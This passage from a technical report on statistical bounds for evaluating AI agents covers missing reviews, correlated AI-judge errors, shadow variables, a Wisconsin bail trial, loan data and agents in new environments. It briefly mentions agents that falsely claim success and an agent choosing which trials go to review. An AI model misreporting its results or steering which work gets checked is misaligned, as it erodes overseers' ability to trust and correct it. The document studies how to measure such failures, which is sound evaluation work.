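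$$\underline{w} \le \frac{dP_{\text{needed}}}{dP_{\text{observed}}} \le \bar{w}$$

If both limits are 1, the two distributions are the same and the result is the usual point estimate. If the upper limit is infinite, the result is a worst-case bound that depends only on the range of possible outcomes. Limits between these extremes give partial-identification bounds, so all three ways of reporting the gap can come from the same calculation.

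For the company's original 1,000 tasks, a convenient restriction is on the odds of a miss. Among judged tasks the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose the odds among unjudged tasks are at most $\Gamma$ times higher or lower. The miss rate among unjudged tasks then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+9\Gamma} \le m \le \frac{\Gamma}{9+\Gamma}$$

and the gap is still $0.07 + 0.3m$.

| Largest difference in odds ($\Gamma$) | Gap, verdicts only | Gap, verdicts and instructions |
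|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.6% to 12.5% | 8.6% to 12.5% |
| 5 | 7.7% to 17.7% | 8.5% to 17.7% |
| 20 | 7.2% to 27.7% | 8.5% to 25% |
| No limit | 7% to 37% | 8.5% to 25% |

Once $\Gamma$ exceeds 13.5, the instructions alone determine the upper bound, so there is no point in arguing whether 20 is too high. The values worth debating are between about 1 and 10, where evidence on why reviewers skip tasks could change the answer.

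The minimum subpopulation size in distributionally robust evaluation works in a similar way. If the subpopulation must include every task, the result is the ordinary average. If it can be as small as 20% of tasks, some tasks can get up to five times their usual weight. Dorn and Yap borrow some of their methods from research on distributional robustness, but their calculation changes the assumed outcomes of unjudged tasks, while distributionally robust evaluation changes how much each kind of judged task counts.

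The 0.14% limit for the 3,000 trials assumes that the 900 unjudged trials fail as often as the judged ones. If they could fail up to ten times as often, the limit rises to about 0.5%. For the limit to reach 30%, they would have to fail about 700 times as often. That seems absurd if reviewers ran out of time, but much less so if the agent chose which trials to submit for review.

Relaxing an assumption can abruptly make the bounds infinite. In one of Dorn and Yap's simulations, the assumption limits how much the probability of observing an outcome can depend on the outcome itself, and the bounds become infinite as soon as this limit passes 10 percentage points. A company that judges only 10% of one type of task could face the same problem. If it allows the probability of judging a task to vary with the outcome by more than 10 percentage points, the worst outcomes might never be judged, and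 its average loss has no upper bound unless something caps the loss from those outcomes.

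## How far AI judges and other proxies narrow the bounds

A company that would withdraw its agent at a gap of 12% can't decide from bounds of 8.5% to 25%. But it also has an AI judge, which labeled 60 of the 300 otherwise unjudged tasks as misses. If the company accepts every label as correct, the gap is 13%. A more cautious evaluator can assume only a limit on how often the judge errs, then work out which miss rates remain possible.

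### AI labels alone rule nothing out

The labels provide no information about the miss rate unless the company assumes something about the judge's accuracy. Recall that the share of tasks flagged, $w$, depends on the true miss rate $\pi$ and the judge's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$:

$$w = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)$$

If $s$ and $1-c$ both equal $w$, the right-hand side becomes $\pi w + (1-\pi)w$, which equals $w$ for every value of $\pi$.

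So any miss rate from 0 to 100% fits the labels. In the company's case, the judge might flag a fifth of all tasks at random. It would then flag about 60 of the 300 tasks whether none or all of them missed.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* extends this proof to any number of judges and prompts. With three judges, $w$ becomes the share of tasks that receive a particular pattern of answers, such as two flags and a pass. If each pattern is as common among misses as among successes, the shares are consistent with any miss rate. Assuming that the judges do better than chance doesn't help, because their advantage could be tiny. Collecting more labels doesn't help either. Without further assumptions, a valid 95% confidence interval must cover the whole range from 0 to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

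People often use several judges because they take agreement as a sign of accuracy, and it would be good evidence if the judges made their errors independently. Three independent judges would seldom all flag the same successful task by mistake, so frequent agreement would mean that they were responding to the truth. The statisticians Dawid and Skene used this reasoning in 1979 to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. But language models with similar training may all flag the same success for the same bad reason. Asking one model the same question in five wordings is even less informative, because a model that misjudges a task in one wording will probably misjudge it in the others.

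There is good evidence that AI judges share their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open-weight models and compared their choices between pairs of answers with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

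$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which is about 3.5 for these ten. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Better judges made fewer mistakes but shared more of them.

Adding judges soon stops helping, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found an average error correlation of 0.39. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli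 took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

### Bounds from a judge's minimum accuracy

The labels become useful once the company can defend a minimum for the judge's sensitivity, $a$, and for its specificity, $b$. The judge then flags at least a share $a$ of the misses, so $w$ is at least $a\pi$. It flags at most all of the misses and a share $1-b$ of the successes, so $w$ is at most $\pi + (1-\pi)(1-b)$. Rearranging these two inequalities gives

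$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \pi \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}$$

A negative lower bound is set to 0, and an upper bound above 1 is set to 1. The upper bound is reached if the judge raised no false alarms and overlooked as many misses as its minimum sensitivity allows. The lower bound is reached if the judge caught every miss and raised as many false alarms as its minimum specificity allows. Both cases are consistent with the labels and the two minimums, so the bounds are sharp.

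Suppose the company can defend a sensitivity of at least 0.75 and a specificity of at least 0.90. With 20% of the unjudged tasks flagged, the miss rate among them is between

$$\frac{0.20+0.90-1}{0.90} \approx 11.1\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.20}{0.75} \approx 26.7\%$$

That is between 33 and 80 misses. Adding the 70 misses from verdicts puts the overall gap between 10.3% and 15.0%. This range is 4.7 points wide, compared with 16.5 points from verdicts and instructions. The point correction for judge error, which treats 0.75 and 0.90 as exact, gives a gap of 11.6%. A company that would withdraw the agent at a gap of 16% can now keep it, but one that would withdraw it at 12% still can't decide.

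The width of the range for $\pi$ shows what kind of judge the company should look for:

$$w\,\frac{1-a}{a} + (1-w)\,\frac{1-b}{b}$$

When the judge flags few tasks, most of the width usually comes from the second term, which depends on specificity. In the example, raising the minimum specificity from 0.90 to 0.95 narrows the range for the unjudged tasks from 15.6 points to 10.9. Raising the minimum sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.80 narrows it only to 13.9.

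The company can also combine the judge with the written instructions. Suppose 24 of the judge's 60 flags are on the 135 tasks that the instructions settle, and the other 36 are on the 165 open tasks. Applying the same minimums to the open tasks alone gives between 22 and 48 misses. Adding the 15 misses known from the instructions and the 70 from verdicts puts the gap between 10.7% and 13.3%. These bounds require the judge to reach its minimum accuracy on the open tasks, which are probably the hardest to judge.

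### A test on toxic text

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* applies these bounds to 1,000 text responses that experts had already classified, 65% of them as toxic. The three AI judges were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all now old models.

| Judge | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7% to 70.7% |
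| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The true share must lie in all three ranges, which overlap from 49.7% to 70.7%. This is the same as the range from GPT-4 alone, so the other two judges did not narrow the bounds. A linear program that used every combination of the three answers gave the same result.

Knowing which judge gave which answer still narrows the bounds. If the evaluator had stored only the number of judges that flagged each response, the bounds would have been 34.8% to 73.1%, almost twice as wide. Flags from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo would then look the same as flags from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, although GPT-4 is far more accurate than Claude-2. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the vote counts were available, and the bounds ran from 55.4% to 100%. Storing each judge's answer separately takes almost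 no extra effort, so evaluators have little reason not to do it.

The accuracy figures are estimates from 650 toxic and 350 non-toxic responses. Replacing each one with a lower confidence limit widens the bounds from all three judges to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Sampling error would also matter to the company, because it has only 70 misses with verdicts. If its judge caught 53 of those 70 and correctly passed 567 of the 630 successes, the lower confidence limits would be about 0.64 for sensitivity and 0.874 for specificity. The gap would then be between 9.5% and 16.4%. To support minimums of 0.75 for sensitivity and 0.90 for specificity, with 95% confidence in both, the company would need a judge that caught about 60 of the 70 misses and passed about 582 of the 630 successes.

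The toxicity study doesn't test whether such bounds hold on new data. The flag rates and the accuracy figures came from the same 1,000 responses, so the first set of bounds was certain to contain 65%. Anyone who treats GPT-4's sensitivity and specificity as exact can recover the 65% from its flag rate. An evaluator who measures accuracy on one set of tasks and applies it to another can't be certain that the bounds will contain the true value.

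Repeated prompts can narrow the bounds once the evaluator assumes a minimum accuracy for the judge. In a simulation where 65% of items were truly positive, a judge answered five times about each item. It was assumed to average at least 70% correct answers on positive items and at least 70% on negative ones. The overall share of positive answers gave bounds of 38.3% to 81.2% on the true rate. Counting how many items received each number of positive answers, from zero to five, narrowed them to 47.9% to 78.4%. A true rate of 80%, for example, is too high because even the 80% of items with the most positive answers averaged only 69% positive answers, which is below the assumed minimum.

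### How accurate judges are in practice

A minimum sensitivity to failures of 0.75 and a minimum specificity of 0.90 are realistic for some current AI judges, but not for most of those in one large comparison. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested 30 judges on 931 runs in which agents attempted tasks on Android phones. People had labelled 492 of the runs as successes and 439 as failures. The judges combined six methods with five language models, and their accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The published figures imply that nine of the 30 met both minimums.

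The most accurate judge was Gemini 3 Flash, given a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots from each run. It caught about 85% of failures and passed 96% of successes. If the company could defend those figures as minimums, its gap would be between 12.1% and 14.1%, just narrow enough to settle the question for a manager with a threshold of 12%.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the bounds it will give. One judge built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 80% of the time, but it passed 98% of successes and caught only 60% of failures. Another, built on GPT-5-mini, was right 78% of the time, but it caught 94% of failures and passed only 64% of successes. If each flagged 20% of the company's unjudged tasks, the first would put the miss rate on those tasks between about 18% and 33%, and the second would put it between 0 and 21%. The second judge's lower bound is 0 because all of its flags could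 be false alarms.

In general, the lower bound is zero unless the judge flags more than a share $1-b$ of tasks. This is a serious problem for rare failures. If an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks, a judge would need a specificity above 99.99% before its flag rate could show that any deletions occurred. The upper bound can still be useful. If a judge flags one task in 10,000 and catches at least half of all deletions, then deletions happen in at most one task in 5,000.

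Some judges miss many more failures than they invent. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, found this pattern for three judges under every prompt it tried. Another judge often declined to assess the misaligned answers. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tests whether office agents leak sensitive information, 38 of the 43 disagreements between the AI judge and people were leaks the judge had missed. The paper therefore describes its measured leak rate as a lower bound. That is reasonable but not strictly correct, because the other five disagreements were false alarms and, by the formula, the flag rate is a guaranteed lower bound only if specificity is 1.

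### Weak shadow variables

Chen and colleagues use AI labels without assuming any minimum accuracy. They assume instead that, among cases with the same true outcome and the same recorded facts, the label is unrelated to whether anyone recorded the outcome. Write $F$ for the label, $Y$ for the outcome, $X$ for the recorded facts, and $R=1$ when the outcome is on record. The assumption is

$$P(F \mid Y, X, R=1) = P(F \mid Y, X, R=0)$$

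Chen and colleagues call a label that meets this condition a weak shadow variable. The label can be biased or inaccurate, and even random noise qualifies, although it doesn't narrow the bounds. Older shadow-variable methods also require the label to distinguish outcomes well enough to give a single answer. Chen and colleagues use the word "weak" because they drop this requirement.

Suppose 200 customers use a service, and 100 of them rate it as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3). An AI judge reads every conversation and decides whether the service solved the problem. Among the customers who left ratings, it answers yes for 10% of those who chose poor, 70% of those who chose fair and 90% of those who chose good. It also answers yes for 50 of the 100 customers who left no rating. If $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the numbers of silent customers who would have chosen each rating, then

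$$n_1+n_2+n_3 = 100, \qquad 0.1n_1+0.7n_2+0.9n_3 = 50$$

At one extreme, about 33 of the silent customers would have chosen poor and 67 fair, for an average of 1.67. At the other, 50 would have chosen poor and 50 good, for an average of 2. Without the judge, the average could be anything from 1 to 3.

For more ratings and labels, a pair of linear programs finds the extremes. Let $\alpha(f,y)$ be the share of all customers who left rating $y$ and received label $f$, let $\alpha(y)$ be the total share who left rating $y$, and let $\beta(f)$ be the share who left no rating and received label $f$. The unknown $o_y$ is the number of missing ratings of $y$ for each one on record. The programs minimise and maximise the average rating:

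$$\sum_y y\,\alpha(y)(1+o_y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y \alpha(f,y)\,o_y = \beta(f) \text{ for every } f,\quad o_y \ge 0$$

Each label value adds one equation, so five possible ratings and a yes-or-no label give five unknowns and two equations. These equations usually leave a range of possible averages. If the evaluator has recorded facts about the customers, they run the programs separately for each group and average the results.

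The company's verdicts have only two values, so its judge's labels provide two equations for two unknowns and give a single answer. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90 on the judged tasks, the miss rate among the unjudged ones would be 15.4%. This matches the point correction because the shadow-variable assumption implies that the judge's error rates are identical on judged and unjudged tasks. The method's bounds are more useful for finer outcomes, such as star ratings or costs.

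The programs also assume that every possible outcome has some chance of appearing in the records. If customers with the worst experiences never left a rating, there would be no recorded cases to scale up, and the method would estimate the frequency of such experiences as zero. An evaluator would face the same problem if nobody reported an agent's worst failures.

### The customer-service test

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Independent annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5, so the researchers knew the true average. To simulate which customers would have left a rating, they had language models play customers with assigned personas and estimate how likely each one was to respond. Separately, language models labeled the conversations, for example by whether the customer's problem was resolved.

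The labels narrowed the bounds on the average rating from a width of 2.05 points to an average width of 0.23 points, a reduction of about 89%. The midpoint of the narrower interval was, on average, 0.06 points from the true value.

The labels narrowed the bounds this much even though their correlation with the ratings averaged only 0.29 to 0.39, depending on the prompt. The method can work with such weak labels because it only has to infer the overall mix of missing ratings, not each individual one. Yes-or-no questions about whether the service had resolved the problem gave the narrowest intervals, at 0.16 points. Prompts that included the customer's persona tended to predict ratings better but were also more likely to pick up traits that affected whether the customer responded. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model about the task and leaving out personal details.

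The conversations and ratings were real, but language models simulated whether customers responded. The test shows how much the bounds narrow if customers respond as simulated, but it can't show that real customers satisfy the assumption. Even in the simulation, the assumption held only approximately. For customers with the same rating, the simulated chance of responding differed by up to about 4.5 points between labels, on average across ratings and models.

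Chen and colleagues allow for such violations by letting the odds of leaving no rating vary with the label. These odds can differ by a factor of up to $e^{\rho}$ from the average for customers with the same rating. Here $\rho$ measures the size of the violation, and setting it to zero restores the original assumption. An evaluator can raise $\rho$ until the decision changes.

### When accuracy does not carry over

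The company's range of 10.3% to 15.0% is valid only if the minimum accuracy it measured on judged tasks also holds on unjudged ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect this. A judge's sensitivity depends only on how it classifies misses, and its specificity only on how it classifies successes, so neither changes just because misses become more common.

But a judge's error rates can change if the misses are of a different kind. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with human annotators on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with people about whether an agent had, for example, kept its working environment intact. They did much worse at judging whether it had followed its instructions, which required them to track its actions through long logs. Suppose the company's judge catches 90% of obvious misses and 40% of subtle ones. If 70% of the misses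 among judged tasks are obvious, its sensitivity there is 0.75. If only 30% of the misses among unjudged tasks are obvious, its sensitivity on those is 0.55.

The table shows how the company's bounds change if the judge is less accurate on unjudged tasks. The instructions keep the lower bound from falling below 8.5%.

| Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 10.3% to 15.0% |
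| 0.55 | 0.90 | 10.3% to 17.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 8.5% to 15.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 8.5% to 19.0% |

A drop of this size in sensitivity is plausible. Wang and colleagues' results imply that their simple judge built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B caught about 86% of failures on one of six task sources and about 75% on the other five combined. An evaluator who had measured the judge's sensitivity only on the first source would have set its minimum too high for the rest.

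The drop can be much larger if the judge's labels influence which tasks people review. Suppose 100 tasks miss the intent and the judge flags 60 of them. Reviewers then check 90% of the flagged tasks and 30% of the others. They see 54 flagged misses and 12 unflagged ones, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 82%. Among the 34 misses they never check, the judge flagged only 6, or 18%. Reviewing flagged tasks more often helps find failures, but the measured sensitivity then can't serve as a minimum for the unreviewed tasks. If review rates depend only on the flag, the company can correct for this by reweighting, because verdicts are then missing at random given the flag.

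Judges may also be worst at recognising the failures people are most likely to overlook. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which an agent wrongly claimed to have succeeded. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks, no judge scored above 0.65 at distinguishing these runs from real successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the complete task specification didn't help. If the scores for each kind of run were normally distributed with equal spread, a judge at 0.65 with a specificity of 0.90 would catch only about 23% of the false claims. With 20% of tasks flagged, the upper bound on their miss rate would be 87%.

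The formula fails completely when a judge flags nothing, because the upper bound is then zero for any positive minimum sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report such a case in tests of a food-ordering agent already in commercial use. The automatic check that decided whether a conversation had passed found no failures in 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model inside the checking system noted suspected bugs in 125, mostly about the shopping cart or the step where customers confirm an order. But its scoring form had no category for these defects, and the final check did not use its scores. An evaluator therefore has to measure the accuracy of the whole process that produces the flags, because a capable model inside it does not guarantee accurate flags.

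The company could test its minimums on a random sample of skipped tasks, but a sample of 60 would probably include only about nine misses, too few to measure sensitivity well. The sample would also estimate the miss rate directly, without any assumption about the judge. Bounds from a judge's minimum accuracy are therefore most useful when the principal can no longer review a random sample but has good evidence from earlier tasks of the same kind.

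## What can be bounded about actions not taken and situations not yet met

More review can't fix selective labels, because the missing outcomes never happened. If a court detains a defendant before trial, it never learns whether that person would have returned for the hearing or committed a crime if released. The court's records show how released defendants behaved, but judges released them because they seemed safe.

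Selective labels cause the most trouble when someone wants to change how decisions are made. An AI system that would release more defendants than judges do differs from them in exactly the cases with no recorded outcome. A company likewise has no recorded outcomes for actions that neither its agent nor its staff took, and the problem is worse for situations no agent has met yet.

### A bail trial in Wisconsin

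*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either releases an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A lottery decided whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case. The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial.

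The researchers count an error when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The records show the first kind of error but not the second, so nobody can calculate the judge's total error rate.

The lottery nevertheless shows how much the recommendations change that rate. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases without recommendations and 1,000 with them. Apart from chance, the same number of arrestees in each group, $N$, would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives bonds to 560 of these arrestees in the first group and 580 in the second, the judge needlessly demands bail from $N-560$ and $N-580$ arrestees. Nobody knows $N$, but it cancels when we subtract, so the recommendations prevented 20 needless demands. The data therefore point-identify the change in the error rate, but not the error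 rate in either group.

In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes. The judge agreed with the algorithm in 75.5% of cases after seeing its recommendation and in 69.9% without seeing it.

### Why agreement narrows the bounds

It is harder to tell how the algorithm would do if it decided alone, because the trial had no cases in which it did. But the researchers know what it recommended in every case. For the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation, the judge's decisions compare with the algorithm's recommendations as follows.

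| | Algorithm recommends signature bond | Algorithm recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 54.1% | 20.7% |
| Judge demands cash bail | 9.4% | 15.8% |

Cases in which the judge and the algorithm agree can't affect the difference between their error rates, as with two agents that produce the same outcome. In 20.7% of cases, the judge gave a bond against the algorithm's recommendation, and the records show how those people behaved. The unknown outcomes that matter are all in the other disagreements, the 9.4% of cases where the judge demanded bail and the algorithm would have given a bond.

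Let $b$ be the share of the 20.7% who misbehaved, and $h$ the share of the 9.4% who would have misbehaved on a signature bond. The algorithm's error rate minus the judge's is

$$0.207(1-2b) + 0.094(2h-1)$$

We know $b$ from the records, but $h$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The difference could therefore fall anywhere in a range 18.8 percentage points wide, which is twice the share of cases with unknown outcomes. If the two disagreed in this way only 1% of the time, the range would be 2 points wide.

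The other half of the trial narrows the range further. When the judge saw the recommendations, the share of cases in which the judge demanded bail and the algorithm would have given a bond was only 7.4%. The lottery made the two groups of cases alike, so outcomes from one group also tell us about the other. Write $A=0$ when the algorithm recommends a bond, $D=0$ when the judge gives one, and $Y=1$ when the arrestee misbehaves. If $z$ labels the two groups, the width of the sharp bounds is

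$$2\left[P(A=0) - \max_z P(Y=1,D=0,A=0 \mid z) - \max_z P(Y=0,D=0,A=0 \mid z)\right]$$

One maximum uses the group that reveals more misbehaviour, and the other uses the group that reveals more good behaviour. With the trial's numbers, the bounds are at most about 14.8 points apart. Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the formula separately to each set of cases with the same recorded facts and then average the results, which can narrow the bounds further.

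They found that the algorithm alone would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. Its total error rate was also significantly higher for new violent crime, but not clearly higher for the other two outcomes. The formula may explain this difference. Suppose 5% of the people released against the algorithm's advice committed a violent crime. The algorithm's error rate would then be between 9 and 28 points above the judge's, even without data from the other half of the trial. If 25% of them missed a court date, the range for that outcome would be about 1 to 20 points, and sampling error could easily push the lower end below zero.

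Whether the judge is preferable also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the data show that the judge is preferable if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a bond for someone who then misbehaves. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data showed that the algorithm was preferable.

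These comparisons depend on a narrow definition of error, based only on how an arrestee would behave on a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime whether or not the judge demanded bail, the researchers count the demand as correct even though it prevented nothing. They also assume that the recommendation affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge told an arrestee about the recommendation and this changed the arrestee's behavior.

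### Testing a system that took no part in the trial

The same bounds work for any system whose decisions an evaluator can compute for past cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an older language model, the facts the algorithm uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the algorithm, it would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judge did.

Before giving an AI agent any authority, a company could test it by running it alongside staff, recording what it would have decided, and comparing its decisions with theirs wherever they disagreed. This suits single decisions, such as whether to approve a refund, much better than long tasks. In a long task, the agent's first different action may lead to a situation the staff never reached, so their records can't show what would have happened next.

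### Limiting what the records leave out

Bounds without further assumptions are useful in the bail trial because the judge rarely demanded bail when the algorithm would have given a bond, but they are far too wide when most outcomes are missing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) analysed 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third ended in a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. If every applicant had received a loan, the five-month default rate could have been anywhere from about 0.7% to 67%.

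Lenders could get a single estimate by assuming that applicants with the same recorded facts would default equally often whether or not they got a loan. That assumption fails if something missing from the records affects both who gets a loan and who defaults, a problem called unobserved confounding. For instance, applicants who turn down the bank's offer because they have found credit elsewhere may differ in risk from those who accept.

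Rambachan and colleagues limit how much such differences can matter. For applicants with recorded facts $x$, let $\mu_1(x)$ be the default rate among those who got a loan and $\pi_0(x)$ the share who didn't get one. Let $\delta(x)$ be the amount by which the second group's default rate would have exceeded the first group's. The default rate for all these applicants is then

$$\mu(x) = \mu_1(x) + \pi_0(x)\,\delta(x)$$

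The analyst can get $\mu_1$ and $\pi_0$ from the records but has to set limits on $\delta$. The analyst could assume that people without loans would default at least as often as similar borrowers but at most $k$ times as often, which puts $\delta(x)$ between 0 and $(k-1)\mu_1(x)$. If $k=2$ and we ignore differences in the recorded facts, the default rate for all applicants would be between 2.0% and 3.3%.

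This resembles the assumption that the company's unjudged tasks miss at most twice as often as judged ones, but the limit now applies within each group of similar cases. The records already account for some of the difference between people with and without loans, so the analyst has to defend a limit only on the rest, which is usually easier.

An analyst can also derive the limits from a related outcome. Suppose that whether borrowers default on a credit card matches whether they default on their loan 95% of the time, and that the match would be as good among people without loans. If 4% of the people without loans defaulted on a card, between 1% and 9% of them would have defaulted on a loan. The lower figure assumes that all the card defaulters would have repaid the loan, and the upper figure assumes that none of them would have. Randomly assigning cases to strict and lenient decision makers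 also gives limits, by the same reasoning as in the example of the company's busy and quiet weeks.

### What the limits did to a credit score

To see how much these limits matter, Rambachan and colleagues built a credit score from the funded loans and estimated its accuracy for all applicants. They measured accuracy by the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, coded 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. If there was no unobserved confounding, this error was 0.143. If unfunded applicants could be up to twice as likely to default as similar funded ones, it could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182.

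These errors are large for such a rare event. If 2% of people defaulted, predicting a 2% chance for everyone would give an error of only about 0.02. The exercise is therefore more useful for seeing how the bounds respond to the assumption than for judging how well a bank can predict default.

Assuming no unobserved confounding, the score was less accurate for poorer applicants, with an error of 0.169 for applications below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges of possible error for the two groups do not overlap until $k$ reaches 1.69, so for any smaller $k$ the score is less accurate for the poorer group whatever the unfunded applicants would have done. For a larger $k$, the data do not establish a difference. A bank and its critics could therefore focus on whether $k$ could plausibly be as large as 1.69.

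They would also have to agree on a measure of accuracy. Another common measure is how often the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. By that measure, the score was about equally accurate for both groups even with no unobserved confounding, at 0.616 for the poorer applicants and 0.603 for the richer ones.

The limits can also change individual decisions. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score that predicts the highest default risk the limits allow when $k$ is 2. If the bank lent only to the least risky third of applicants, switching to this score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

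### Comparing two ways of deciding

To compare a candidate agent's errors with its staff's, the company can combine a limit on confounding with the fact that decisions on which the two agree cancel out. Suppose the staff decide 1,000 refund requests, and the company learns whether a request was honest only after granting it, when the returned item arrives. An error is a refund for a dishonest request or a refusal of an honest one. The company also records what the agent would have done with each request.

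| | Agent would grant | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Staff granted | 700 | 100, of which 40 were dishonest |
| Staff refused | 50 | 150 |

On the 100 requests that only the staff granted, the agent would have made 60 errors and the staff made 40. On the 50 that only the agent would grant, suppose $f$ were dishonest. The agent would have made $f$ errors there and the staff $50-f$. The agent's total minus the staff's is therefore

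$$(60-40) + f - (50-f) = 2f-30$$

With no assumption about $f$, the agent could make anywhere from 30 fewer errors to 70 more. It makes fewer if less than 30% of those 50 requests were dishonest. If 10% of similar requests that the staff granted were dishonest, the agent makes fewer errors as long as the refused requests were less than three times as likely to be dishonest.

A manager can probably judge whether a factor of three is plausible. It seems too high if the staff only read the same form as the agent, and much more plausible if they also spoke to the customers. The 150 requests that both would refuse don't affect the choice.

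### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even if the company knew the result of every possible action in one environment, it might not know what its agent would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much past behaviour reveals about future choices. They assume that an agent acts as if it had a model of the world and chose the action with the highest average utility under that model. An observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model.

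They call an agent grounded in an environment if it is right about the effects of each decision there. Formally, for every decision $d$,

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V)$$

where $V$ stands for all the recorded variables, $P_d$ for their true distribution after decision $d$, and $\hat{P}_d$ for the distribution that the agent expects. A grounded agent can still be wrong about what would happen in a different environment. Its preference gap between two decisions is the difference between the average utilities it expects from them:

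$$\Delta = \hat{E}[Y \mid \text{new environment}, d_1] - \hat{E}[Y \mid \text{new environment}, d_0]$$

Here $Y$ is the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent will choose $d_1$ if the gap is positive and $d_0$ if it is negative. If every possible gap is on the same side of zero, an observer can rule out one of the decisions without looking inside the agent.

### A medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an invented medical AI that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of helping patients recover. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure level A and the rest have level B. Both the agent and the observer know the following shares of all patients.

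| | Level A, recovers | Level A, doesn't | Level B, recovers | Level B, doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients in training and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the agent prefers treatment 1. Suppose it must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level A. The patients who would have been at level A anyway should respond as before, but nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that level. The agent might expect treatment 0 to cure anywhere from 20% to 80% of all patients, and treatment 1 anywhere from 40% to 100%. Its preference gap is therefore between $0.4-0.8=-0.4$ and $1.0-0.2=0.8$.

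Zero is inside that range, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that both fit the training data perfectly. For patients taking the second drug, an agent with the first model expects treatment 1 to cure 80% and treatment 0 to cure 20%. An agent with the second model expects treatment 1 to cure 40% and treatment 0 to cure 80%. The two agents would behave identically throughout training and then choose different treatments for these patients.

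The arithmetic is the same as for missing verdicts. When a change sets a recorded variable to $z$, and a share $P(z)$ of the training cases already had that value under either decision, the bounds are

$$P_{d_1}(z, Y=1) - P_{d_0}(z, Y=1) \;\pm\; [1-P(z)]$$

In the example this is $0.2 \pm 0.6$. The unseen 60% play the same role as the 300 tasks without a verdict. Suppose instead that 90% of training patients had been at level A, and that the share of all patients who were at that level and cured had been 0.3 higher under treatment 1 than under treatment 0. The gap would then be at least 0.2, and the observer could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

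A stronger assumption, that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery, gives a single answer. Patients who were already at level A would then show how everyone would respond at that level. Among them, treatment 1 cured everyone who received it and treatment 0 cured half, so the gap would be 0.5. This assumption is as strong as assuming that verdicts are missing at random, and it is false in both of the models just described, where the gaps are 0.6 and −0.4.

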